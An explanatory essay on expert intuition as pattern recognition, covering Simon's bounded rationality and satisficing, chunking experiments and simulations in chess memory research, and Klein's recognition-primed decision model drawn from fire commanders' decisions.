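# Expert intuition as recognition, and whether it is a form of bounded rationality

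## Expert intuition and three pictures of rational choice

Expert intuition is the ability of people with long practice in a field to judge or choose quickly, and often well, without being able to say in detail how they did it. Psychologists have studied it in chess masters, nurses, firefighters and doctors. It also interests economists and philosophers, because it is hard to reconcile with the usual idea that a rational choice is one somebody has thought through. Much of the later work builds on or disputes an explanation by Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American who worked in economics, psychology and computer science and won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for research on decision-making in organisations.

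One of Simon's cases is a chess master who plays several weaker opponents at once. In a tournament, the master would look far ahead, working through replies and counter-replies. In simultaneous play, the master hardly does this, and instead sees a weakness the opponent has created and plays a move that exploits it. According to Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), this play is only slightly weaker than the master's tournament play.

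So the master finds a good move almost at once, after comparing very few alternatives. Whether this is a rational way to choose depends largely on whether "rational" applies to the move or to how the master arrived at it.

### What Simon meant by intuition

Simon introduced the definition with an invented scene. A woman in Singapore, whose friends consider her an expert cook, is explaining a new recipe when one of them asks how long the dish should stay in the oven. She answers, then adds that she has no systematic rules for this, only intuition and experience. Simon thought she had briefly stated psychologists' theory of expert performance.

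Simon observed that in everyday speech people call an expert's answer intuitive when it comes quickly and the expert cannot describe in detail the process that produced it. His explanation is that the situation contains a cue, a feature that carries information about how things stand or what to do, and this cue gives the expert access to something in memory that supplies the answer. In his words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He compares it to meeting a friend in the street. People know at once who it is and recall a good deal about the friend, yet they could not describe the friend's features well enough for a stranger to pick out the face.

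An observer uses the marks to decide which performances to call intuitive. The claim that recognition produces those performances is empirical, and it could be false, or true of cooks but not of managers. The marks are also too broad on their own, because lucky guesses and flinches are fast and unexplained too.

Experience distinguishes intuition from guesses and instincts. Psychologists disagree about how to define intuition, but the review *Intuition and Insight* finds common ground in the idea of a process that rests on experience, runs with very little awareness and ends in a spontaneous hunch. A pure guess draws on no relevant memory, so over many trials it should do no better than chance. An instinct, in the strict sense, needs no training. In practice, people blur the distinction between intuition and instinct. Clinicians often equate intuition with "gut feelings" and report actual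 bodily sensations, as *Diagnosing intuition* (2025) notes. The phrase tends to associate intuition with the body and instinct, and rationality with the intellect, but a gut feeling may still come from years of clinical experience.

Insight is harder to separate from intuition. Zhang, Lei and Li (2016), in *Approaching the Distinction between Intuition and Insight*, propose that intuition settles a yes-or-no question while insight finds the solution. Someone who looks at the words "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" may sense that another word connects them before "cheese" comes to mind. Sensing the connection would be intuition, and finding the word would be insight. By this definition, however, neither Simon's cook nor the chess master has an intuition, because the cook names a time and the chess master names a move. *Pathfinding* (2025) gives more weight to a different contrast, that intuition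 stays implicit while insight brings sudden, explicit understanding. This suits expert choice better, because a person with an insight can usually explain why the answer works, whereas the cook cannot explain hers, at least not in any detail.

Many psychologists place intuition within a broader division between automatic and deliberate processing, popularly called System 1 and System 2. Automatic processing is effortless and involuntary, like reading a word on a sign, while deliberate processing takes effort and control, like multiplying two large numbers. Expert intuition is automatic, but so are habit and prejudice, so calling a judgment automatic doesn't tell us whether it is good. The two labels also need not refer to separate systems. *Hunches that matter* (2025) reports criticism of models that completely separate the two, and growing interest in accounts that combine them. Simon's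 chess master, who relies on recognition in one setting and adds much analysis in another, is an early example in favor of combining them.

### Three pictures of rational choice

In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon compared the main theories of how people reason their way to a choice, three of which he set out in the opening chapter. All three rest on a modest view of what reason can do. Simon called reason "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*), meaning that it can help people find a way to their ends but can do little to help them decide which ends to have. It needs values and facts as inputs before it can start, a point of Simon's that Spender (2024) places at the head of *Simon and Knight*. The theories therefore take the expert's goal as given, such as a chess master's goal of winning, and differ over what it takes to pursue that goal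 rationally.

Subjective expected utility theory is the most demanding. It has four requirements, which Smus lists:

1. The chooser has a well-defined utility function, a number for how good each possible outcome would be.
2. The chooser has a well-defined set of alternatives to choose from.
3. The chooser can assign consistent probabilities to all the future events that matter, taken together.
4. The chooser picks the alternative with the highest expected utility.

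The probabilities are "subjective" because they are the chooser's own degrees of belief. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility u of each outcome x by its probability p and adds the results:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares two gambles. The first offers an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20, and the second has the same outcomes but a two-thirds chance of losing. If utility is just money, the first has an expected value of €5 and the second of €0, so a rational agent prefers the first.

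Simon called this the Olympian model. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, acknowledged that to comply fully with it, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. But the mathematics does not strictly require anyone to calculate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a person's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, a formula of this kind represents them, whatever went on in the person's head. An expert who chose instantly could in principle meet those conditions. The theory would then describe the pattern in the expert's choices but would not explain the process that produced them, which was what interested Simon.

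In Simon's own picture, the behavioural one, people deal with one problem, or a few, at a time, without anything like a complete list of options or a joint probability distribution over the future. To do this, they need a way to focus attention, a way to generate alternatives, and the ability to gather facts about their surroundings and draw inferences from them.

The intuitive picture emphasises judgments made without explicit calculation and the role of emotion in thought. On this view, emotion can be useful because it interrupts a person's thinking and turns their attention to something more urgent. Simon saw no contradiction between this picture and the others, and argued that it is part of the behavioural one.

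### Bounded rationality and the sale of a house

The behavioural picture rests on bounded rationality, which is goal-directed choice by procedures that fit limited attention, memory, knowledge and computing power. McSweeney, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (2010), traces the idea to a 1953 study Simon wrote for the RAND Corporation, and the phrase to a 1957 book. A boundedly rational person pursues a purpose sensibly within human limits, so "bounded" does not mean irrational or careless.

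Simon's 1955 paper, which McSweeney introduces, illustrates the idea with someone selling a house. The seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and judges offers only by whether they reach it. Simon calls this standard the aspiration level, and he calls taking the first option that meets it satisficing. An obvious objection is that a rational seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon replies that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come one after another and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

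Simon also worked out what an optimal seller would do. The right acceptance price for any day equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing that day and continuing optimally from the next. If there is a last day, the seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from it.

Suppose the seller must sell the house within three days and receives one offer each day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller must accept any offer, and the average is $15,000. On the second day the optimal seller therefore refuses $12,000, and the average price from that day on is $16,000. On the first day the optimal seller therefore refuses even $15,000 and accepts only $18,000. This plan averages about $16,667. A satisficer who accepts the first offer of $15,000 or more, and takes less only on the last day, averages about $16,333.

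The optimal seller gains about $333 more than the satisficer, but has to know the odds for every day in advance. The example favors satisficing a little, because the result depends on the aspiration level and $15,000 happens to be a good one. A seller content with $12,000 would sell on the first day for an average of $15,000, and a seller who insisted on $20,000 would wait until the last day and also average $15,000.

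Simon suggested that people who don't know the probabilities start with a high aspiration level and adjust it as they see offers, raising it when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are hard to find. A more persistent seller might instead keep the price and widen the search for buyers. The same method works for goals that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets them all, without deciding how much a better climate is worth in dollars.

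One could still ask how long it is optimal to keep searching, given the time and effort that searching takes. Simon's 1955 paper accepts that this would make sense if people knew how much time and effort was involved, but says that in general they do not.

The two sellers also differ in the kind of rationality we can credit them with. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions. Once the goal is fixed, the environment alone determines the answer. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that meets set nutritional requirements at known prices, which has one correct solution regardless of how anyone finds it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. For many problems, only the procedural standard is useful in practice. There is a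 shortest route through a large number of cities, but no feasible amount of computing is guaranteed to find it, so a theory of rational route-planning has to describe good methods for finding good routes.

The substantive and procedural standards can also lead to different judgments in an easy task. In an experiment that Simon describes, people predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are 0. Always saying X would be right 70% of the time, but people almost never do this. They look for a pattern, end up saying X about 70% of the time, and are right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is plainly a failure by the substantive standard, but less clearly one by the procedural standard, since looking for a pattern is reasonable in most of life, where there often is one.

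The 1976 definition is hard to apply to expert intuition. If procedural rationality requires deliberation, the chess master in front of a row of boards seems to have little or none. But the same paper puts the master's encyclopaedic knowledge of significant patterns, alongside selective search, at the core of "his procedural rationality in selecting a chess move". Simon evidently counted using that knowledge as part of a rational procedure, though it is not obvious that "deliberation" covers this. Either the definition is too narrow or the quick move is rational only in a derived sense, perhaps because of the years of study behind it.

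### Who counts as an expert

Testing any of this requires experts, and identifying them is harder than it sounds. Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, notes that Plato already doubted whether even a wise person could tell a real physician from a fake one. Gobet puts the number of bogus doctors in the United States at around 10,000. He also recalls a conman who passed as an expert and sold golf-ball finders worth £15 as weapon detectors for £10,000 each, which led to thousands of deaths in Iraq.

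Gobet therefore separates performance-based expertise, which researchers can measure and reproduce in the laboratory, from reputation-based expertise, which rests on what other people think. Chess expertise is the first kind. Chess skill has an objective and widely used measure, which is a major reason so much research on intuition is about chess.

The distinction affects how to read nearly every finding about expert intuition. Suppose a researcher asks colleagues to name the best nurses on a ward, then finds that these nurses decide quickly and without comparing options. That may show how skilled nurses decide, or it may show that people who decide quickly and with assurance impress their colleagues. Only a separate measure of how the patients fared could settle which. The problem hardly arises with chess players, because chess has fixed rules, full information and a clear result, which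 make skill easy to measure. But these same features may also make recognition unusually dependable. A result about chess masters is therefore good evidence about people who really are experts, but weaker evidence about a fire crew or a hospital ward.

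## How experience is stored as patterns linked to actions

If intuition is recognition, experts need a large store of things to recognise, and they have to build it with an ordinary memory. Like novices, they can attend to only one thing at a time and hold only a few items in mind, and they tackle unfamiliar problems with much the same methods. This was Simon's starting point, as the psychologists Gobet and Chassy explain in *Expertise and Intuition*. An expert's speed must therefore come from what they have learned.

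### An ordinary memory with larger units

Simon put the limit on short-term memory into an equation. Unless people repeat words to themselves, they lose them after about two seconds, so they can hold on to roughly as much as they can repeat in that time. Retrieving a familiar unit from long-term memory takes about 300 milliseconds, and pronouncing it takes about 80 milliseconds per syllable. If C is the number of units and S the number of syllables, the longest list a person can retain satisfies

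2,000 = 300C + 80S

A one-syllable word uses up 380 milliseconds, so about five of them fit. A three-syllable word uses up 540, so fewer than four fit.

Psychologists call these units chunks, groups of elements that a person has stored in memory and perceives as one thing. In an example from Simon's *The Psychology of Thinking* (1996), "QUV" is three chunks to an English reader and "CAT" is one. Larger chunks let people hold more within the limit. Someone who hears "to be or not to be" as six unrelated words needs 2,280 milliseconds to go through them, which is too long. Someone who knows the line retrieves it once and pronounces six syllables, which takes 780 milliseconds and leaves room for a second line of the same length.

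The equation describes memory for words, and players don't rehearse a chess position aloud. But visual short-term memory is just as limited, holding about four items according to Gobet, so grouping should help there too. A player who sees a castled king and the three pawns in front of it as a single item uses one place in memory instead of four.

### What chess players remember after five seconds

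In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found a large difference in their memory for positions, but not in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could put 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces back in place, while weaker players managed about half. Lemmens and Jongman later repeated the test with the same pieces placed at random, and most of the masters' advantage vanished. Their study appeared only as a footnote in Jongman's 1968 thesis, but it made it very unlikely that masters simply have better memories.

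The experiment that most later work builds on had only three participants: a master, a good amateur (Class A) and a beginner. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed each of them a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. In middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. In endgames, with 12 to 15 pieces, they placed eight, seven and four. On random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

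Sixteen pieces is well short of de Groot's 23 or 24. Chase and Simon attributed this to their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained of not getting the "sense" of these. With nine new positions that avoided this problem, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games, always within a second, but recalled those positions hardly any better than the other five (83% against 79%). Familiarity with parts of positions evidently helped the master, since knowing the whole game added almost nothing.

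To identify these parts, Chase and Simon needed to tell where one chunk ended and the next began. They filmed the same players copying positions that stayed in view, assuming that a player takes in one chunk per glance. The players seldom paused for more than two seconds between placing pieces from the same glance, but the gap averaged about three seconds when they had to look back at the original. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks in the memory task, where there were no glances to count.

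To test whether this rule was arbitrary, they examined how the pieces were related on the board. For each pair of pieces a player placed in succession, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pairs with short pauses in the memory task had much the same mix of relations as pairs within a single glance (a correlation of 0.89), and this mix was not correlated with that of random pairs (−0.03). Pairs with long pauses were much like random pairs (0.87). The chunks were mostly local groups, such as chains of pawns and neighbouring pieces that defend each other.

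If everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, a master should recall larger chunks than weaker players but not more of them. This master, however, recalled both larger chunks and more of them. Part of the reason may be that people setting up a real board can grasp only so many pieces at once, which would break up a large chunk. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon (1996) had 25 players use a computer mouse instead. The largest chunk in each position now averaged about ten pieces for masters, seven for "experts" (the class just below master) and six for Class A players. Masters placed 3.8 chunks per position and experts 4.1, but Class A players placed only 2.3. *Chunks in expert memory* compared real boards with screens and found that players mostly recalled no more than three chunks. Chunk size therefore seems to account for most of the difference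 in recall between stronger and weaker players, though perhaps not all of it.

A player who knows tens of thousands of patterns should find a few of them on a random board by chance, so the theory implies that masters should keep a small advantage there. Chase and Simon's master had none, but in the 1990s a pooled analysis of 13 studies found a small but statistically significant advantage for stronger players, as Simon and Gobet (2000) recount in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*. This finding corrected the well-known textbook result that expertise gives no advantage on random boards, and it supported the theory.

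Simon and Gobet were replying to a rival account by Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang, who proposed in 1998 that experts remember material better the more "goal-relevant constraints" (relationships that matter for the task) it contains and the more the experts attend to them. Real chess positions contain far more of these constraints than random ones. Vicente and Wang also argued that theories of memory skill could not explain chess recall, because reconstructing positions from memory is not part of playing chess.

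The second point is easy to answer, because players learn chunks in order to play but can then use them for anything, including a psychologist's memory test. On the first point, the two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Simon and Gobet say that both theories predict the same direction of effect for most of the disputed experiments. Vicente and Wang describe which material favours experts, while chunking theory also describes how experts take it in and how long that takes. Only chunking theory can therefore explain why five seconds of study should give different results from sixty.

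Vicente and Wang proposed a test that could separate the theories. The usual random boards keep the pieces from a real game and scramble only their positions. If the pieces were also chosen at random, Vicente and Wang expected experts to have no advantage, whereas chunking theory still predicts a small one. Gobet and a colleague ran this test with 36 players, from amateurs to grandmasters, and the stronger players did better, which supports chunking theory. However, not all of the theory's predictions have held. Chase and Simon had expected skill not to matter for recalling random sequences of legal moves, but it mattered a great deal. Only after seeing this result did Simon and Gobet explain that players had five seconds per move, long enough to store many of the moves.

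### How many patterns a master knows

The most commonly quoted estimate of how many patterns a chess master knows is 50,000. Gobet, in *Chunks*, traces it to Simon and Kevin Gilmartin. Their computer simulation recalled positions about as well as a Class A player, and they extrapolated how many more patterns it would need to recall them as well as a master. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to 100,000. Fifty thousand is roughly the size of an educated person's vocabulary, which makes the number seem more plausible.

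The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number far too high. If one chunk could stand for the same arrangement in White or in Black, the total would fall by half, and it would fall further if the chunk could also stand for that arrangement elsewhere on the board. But Pertti Saariluoma had already found evidence that location matters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players recalled the displaced quarters even worse than random positions. When he combined quarters from four different games, each in its usual place, they recalled the board about as well as a real position.

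Gobet and Simon tested the idea with mirror images of chess positions, which keep every relation of attack and defence intact. One kind of reflection swaps White's and Black's arrangements, and the other swaps left and right, so that a king that usually castles on one side appears on the other. With left and right unchanged, masters recalled 77% of the pieces, experts 50% and Class A players 35%. With left and right reversed, the figures fell to 63%, 39% and 28%. The average drop was 10.3 percentage points. A simulation that stored every chunk with its exact location had produced a drop of 11.4 points.

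This is good evidence against chunks that ignore location, but much weaker evidence against chunks that ignore colour. Exchanging White and Black made no reliable difference to the human players. Even in the simulation, which stored colour, it lowered scores by only about two points, because most arrangements occur on both sides and the program had learned them in both colours. Twenty-five players are too few to detect a difference of that size with any confidence. Holding may therefore be wrong about location but right about colour, in which case the estimate of 50,000 chunks would fall to 25,000.

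Later simulations have raised the estimate. One program came close to a master's recall only after storing about 300,000 patterns. The estimates vary so much partly because, in Gobet and Simon's simulations, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so a modest difference in recall can mean twice as many stored patterns. All of these figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

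### How a chunk forms and acquires an action

The programs behind these estimates descend from EPAM, which Edward Feigenbaum and Simon developed to explain how people memorise lists of syllables. EPAM sorts each item through a "discrimination net", a branching series of tests like the key in a field guide to birds. Each branch ends in an image, which holds what the program has stored about items of that kind. Gobet's chess program CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures) works in the same way on positions from master games. Its simulated eye lands on a square and takes in at most the 25 squares around it, and the program sorts the pieces there through the net.

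Suppose the net already has an image of two white pawns, on f2 and g2. The program then encounters a position with those pawns, a third on h2 and the king on g1. The image is correct but incomplete, so the program adds one of the missing pieces, which takes two seconds of simulated time. It can add the rest on later visits. If another position has the third pawn on h3, the full image does not match, and the program grows a new branch with its own image, which takes eight seconds. The program thus builds larger chunks from smaller ones without being told which patterns are worth learning.

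The eight seconds come from experiments on memorizing nonsense syllables, not on chess. In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of these syllables, and his records work out to ten to twelve seconds per syllable. Experiments with students in the 1930s gave ten to fifteen. When the experimenters showed the syllables twice as fast, the students needed twice as many rounds, so the total time hardly changed. *The Psychology of Thinking* claims constancy only to within "a factor of two", which fits these results.

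The original theory held that players keep only labels for familiar chunks in short-term memory, and that long-term memory works too slowly to store anything new about a chess position in five seconds. In 1976 Neil Charness showed that this theory was incomplete. He gave players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it. Such an interruption normally leaves people remembering only about two items, but the chess players' recall hardly suffered. Some of what they had seen must already have reached long-term memory, much faster than the theory allowed. Holding also objected that the theory made storage too slow.

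Two people who trained almost daily for two years to memorise digits learned to repeat lists of 80 or more after hearing them once, at one digit per second. They had built frameworks in long-term memory with empty places, each of which they could fill in a second or less. Building on this, Gobet and Simon proposed that chess players acquire similar frameworks without trying to, and called them templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots for the details that vary.

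CHREST forms templates automatically. When a chunk has at least five elements, and at least three of the branches below it share a feature such as a square or a type of piece, that feature becomes a slot. The core of a template is typically the dozen or so pieces that nearly always stand in the same places after a particular opening, while a slot might hold the square one of the bishops has moved to. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second. Five seconds is too short to form a new chunk, but would be enough to fill up to 20 slots if recognising the template took no time. This explains why an interruption does so little harm and how a master can take in nearly a whole board at a glance.

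So far the theory explains how people remember a position, but not how they know what to do in it. Memory is linked to action by productions, which are stored pairs of a condition and an action in which meeting the condition triggers the action. One of Gobet's examples is "Given an open line, put a rook on it". The action can also be an eye movement towards a square that usually matters, so that what people know directs what they notice next. Productions can also follow one another. In Simon's medical example, the symptoms call up a diagnosis or a reminder to order another test, and the diagnosis then calls up a prognosis and a treatment. He compared the store of productions to an encyclopaedia, with the conditions as its index.

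People usually work out the action slowly at first. A chess player calculates during a game that a certain pawn formation around the enemy king allows a bishop sacrifice, and after enough games, seeing the formation is enough to make the player think of the sacrifice. Gobet and Chassy point out that such a move has often been good in similar positions, but is not guaranteed to be best in this one. They also suggest that chunks acquire emotional associations, so that a dangerous formation makes a player uneasy.

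### Why mastery takes years

Storing patterns in memory evidently takes only a small part of the time needed to become a master. At eight seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours to store, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. Even 300,000 would take only about 667 hours. But Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet, in a 2011 review whose abstract Dienekes (2011) reposted, estimated that nobody becomes a master with less than 3,000 hours of deliberate practice.

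Learning templates may account for much of the rest of the time needed for mastery. Gobet and Simon guess that each template takes "perhaps of the order of hours" to learn, because the player has to meet many variations of a position to learn what stays fixed and what changes. They think masters have several thousand. At one hour each, 3,000 templates would take 3,000 hours, which matches the minimum for mastery. The estimates are too rough for the match to mean much, but they do show that the theory can account for the time.

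Players also have to link chunks to actions, and they can learn which actions to link only by analysing positions and seeing which moves succeed. They can't learn a useful pattern until they come across it, and they spend most of their time at the chessboard on things other than storing new patterns. They forget some of what they store and have to learn it again. Campitelli and Gobet judged practice necessary but not sufficient, and found evidence that general cognitive ability, a sensitive period for learning, handedness and even season of birth also play a part.

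### What the programs reproduce

A running program shows that the proposed mechanisms are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that people use them. The evidence that people do is stronger when the program also matches details of human performance, which the early chess programs did only partly. Simon and Gilmartin had to choose the patterns their program learned, and it never recalled positions as well as a master.

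CHREST finds its own patterns and does considerably better. With 300,000 patterns, it recalled 85% of the pieces in a position, compared with 90% for human masters. Its simulated eye rested on each spot for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for masters. It also reproduces the improvement in recall as viewing time rises from one second to sixty, and the small advantage that skilled players have on random boards.

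CHREST matches human performance less well at the start of learning. Researchers trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. CHREST learned more slowly than they did and formed smaller chunks than their largest ones. Stored patterns also cannot fully explain how human players recall random boards. Gobet and Simon saw players recall groups of six or seven pieces that hardly ever occur in play, and suspected that they were using descriptions such as "three white pawns on a diagonal". So people seem to reason a little about what they see even in this simple task, which CHREST does not do.

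### From many patterns to one move

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart objected to the theory as an account of choice. A chess position contains several chunks, and if each of them triggers a move, the player still has to choose among those moves, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Gobet and Chassy concede that the problem is worse than the Dreyfuses thought, since a single chunk can trigger several moves.

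One answer is that, as Simon noted, a production's conditions can include the person's goal as well as what is in view, so a defending player need not think of every attack linked to similar positions. This shortens the list of moves but will often leave more than one.

Gobet and Peter Jansen built CHUMP, a program that chooses chess moves by a vote among the patterns it has learned. As it goes through master games, it learns patterns of pieces in one net and moves in another, and links the two. When the patterns in a new position suggest different moves, the vote depends on how many patterns support each move and how often that move accompanied them in those games. CHUMP then plays the move that wins the vote, without looking ahead.

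CHUMP shows that recognition alone can produce a single move, so the objection fails in principle. It also answers Holding's complaint that Chase and Simon's chunks were too small to suggest moves. But CHUMP played badly, though it did better in positions that call for general judgment than in those that require exact calculation, roughly as one would expect of intuition. Some of its weakness arose because it learned only from patterns of pieces, whereas human players presumably also have productions for plans and tactical ideas. The rest came from its lack of look-ahead, which Simon always regarded as part of the theory. Chase and Simon held that recognition also works on the positions a player imagines while calculating, so Holding was wrong to think that they had confined it to the position on the board. It is not known whether human players settle conflicts between patterns by anything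 like a vote.

The Dreyfuses also thought that an expert stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole" and does not assemble it from parts. Strong players do sometimes describe and classify positions as single units. The small chunks proposed in 1973 could not explain this, but templates can, because one template may cover most of the board. In this respect the theory has moved towards the Dreyfuses. However, players build up even this overall view piece by piece. Their eyes move from one part of the position to the next, and skilled players' advantage on random boards can only come from local patterns, because such boards have no familiar whole to recognise.

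De Groot raised a different doubt in 1986, arguing that intuition is constructive because it combines elements into new solutions as well as reproducing old ones. The theory can easily explain some novelty. Almost every middle-game position is new as a whole, and Chase and Simon's master recalled unfamiliar ones nearly as well as familiar ones by recognising their parts. A player can likewise apply a stored move to a new position. Inventing a plan that no stored pattern contains is harder to explain. CHUMP can choose only among moves it has already linked to patterns, so its play is no evidence that recognition could produce such a plan.

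## How a recognised situation yields a choice

CHUMP, the program that chose chess moves by recognition alone, played badly, partly because it never looked ahead. People who rely on recognition also need a way to check the actions that come to mind. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues described one in the recognition-primed decision model, which they developed in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders. According to the model, an expert recognises the kind of situation, thinks of one action that usually works in it, and imagines carrying it out before deciding whether to go ahead.

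### The steps of the model

The commander first notices cues, such as the colour of smoke or the sponginess of a roof. If they match a familiar kind of situation, the commander recognises which goals make sense, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people typically do. The commander then imagines taking the typical action in this particular place and orders it if it seems to work. If there is a problem, the commander tries to modify the action, and if that fails, rejects it and turns to the next most typical one.

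Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, describe a rescue that shows most of these steps. A woman had fallen from a highway overpass and lay semi-conscious, face down, across the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge saw that they had to secure her before anyone could move her, and he first thought of the standard equipment, a Kingsley harness. It fastens from the front, and he imagined his crew moving her into position and realised that this would endanger all of them. He then imagined attaching it from behind, but rejected this because he thought it would strain her back. The next standard device, a Howd strap, had the same drawback, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the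 belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on from behind and has only one buckle, so he ordered it, less than a minute after reaching the overpass.

The ladder belt didn't work either. It was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so when the woman began to roll off the supports, she slipped through it. Luckily, she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The lieutenant realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists, but firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue equipment. He had found the flaws in the first two options by imagining the rescue, but he had missed the flaw in the belt, and recognising the situation had never brought the rope to mind.

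Later accounts of the model distinguish three variants (summarised in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, Wilkinson, 2020). In the simplest, the commander recognises the situation and takes the usual action at once. In the second, the situation is unclear, and the commander first works out how it could have come about. In the third, the situation is clear but the action is in doubt, and the commander tests it by imagining what would happen, as the lieutenant did.

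Another of the fire commanders went from the first variant to the second within minutes. He found flames rising through the laundry chute of an apartment building, recognised that the fire was spreading upwards, and wanted a hose on the second floor to stop it from above. He expected this to contain the fire, but it had already climbed past the third floor. Then he saw signs of fire at the front of the top floor, far from the chute. He pictured how it must have risen to the top, hit the ceiling and spread along the hallway. He changed his goal from saving the building to evacuating it, and called for more crews. Without a definite expectation about where the fire would be, he might have taken longer to see that he had misread it.

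### What fire commanders reported

The rescue and the laundry-chute fire come from interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, most of which they or the interviewers had chosen for being difficult or unusual. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed, wanted and considered at each point where the officer could have acted differently.

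Klein and colleagues had expected that commanders, being short of time, would compare only two options instead of many. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it proved too cautious. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted without considering any alternative. At 11 (7%), the situation was unfamiliar and the commander had to invent something to do. Commanders consciously compared options at only 18 (12%), and even then they usually based the choice on a single consideration, such as speed or safety.

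The researchers had also expected commanders to reason from particular fires they remembered, but found only three cases of anything like this. In one, a billboard above a burning building reminded a chief of another billboard that had fallen, so he moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers' many past fires seemed to have merged into general types. This fits the view that experts recognise stored patterns that they have linked to actions through long practice.

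Commanders compared options much more often at one fire that none of them knew how to fight, doing so at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. An oil tank at a pumping station had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and companies from six small towns spent days arguing about what to do. One commander said "our heads were like stone." When consultants with experience of such fires arrived, they saw at once what to do. This is what one would expect if recognition lets commanders skip the comparison. But the pumping-station crews also had more time and made decisions as a group, and either could have led them to compare options more often.

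The 81% figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision point. Officers often did not think they had made a decision, and usually could not name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. Each alternative found this way added another decision made without comparing options, so more persistent interviewers would probably have arrived at a higher percentage. The researchers also did not formally test whether two people would code the same interview alike. The study is decent evidence that commanders seldom remember comparing options, but the exact percentage means little.

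The officers' accounts also depend on memory, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. To limit this, the interviewers asked what officers had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply why they had acted. Before accepting any other account, they also pressed officers for signs that they had compared options, so any pressure was towards reporting more comparison. Still, an officer could easily forget an option he had considered for a second and dismissed.

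One story from the study shows how much such memories, or the write-ups of them, can vary. A captain was spraying water on a house fire, but the room stayed strangely hot and quiet. He ordered his crew out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between this fire and an ordinary one. He told them the story ten years after the event, and they give two versions of it. In one, everybody is out before the floor falls. In the other, the captain is still inside, worrying about a missing man whom he had sent out for a rest, and escapes through a window. Both versions mention the heat and the quiet, so the inference may well be right, but Klein and colleagues offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses and explicitly not as firm evidence.

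### What cameras and simulations add

Video lets researchers rely less on commanders' memories. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) studied first-person footage from incidents attended by the UK fire service. They had it coded independently and used it to help the commanders recall their thinking. The commanders' decisions departed markedly from the models behind official guidance. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton, a psychologist and senior fire officer, says in Cardiff University's interview *Critical decisions* that 20% of decisions followed the official model, and describes the other 80% as intuitive.

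This figure and the 81% from the American interviews measure different things, so one does not replicate the other. A commander who acts from habit or in a panic also departs from the official model, but may not have recognised anything. Video shows what the commander could see and did next, but somebody still has to interpret what happened in between.

Wilkinson analysed video of groups of officials from the emergency services, health bodies and government as they responded to simulated disasters, and found that they also rarely considered alternatives. Yet these groups had to justify their decisions and take account of several parties' views, and Klein had argued that people should rely less on recognition under those conditions. Evidently people can fail to compare options for reasons other than expertise, such as a wish for agreement or a poor meeting agenda. A lack of comparison is therefore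 weak evidence of recognition unless something else shows that the people involved knew the situation well.

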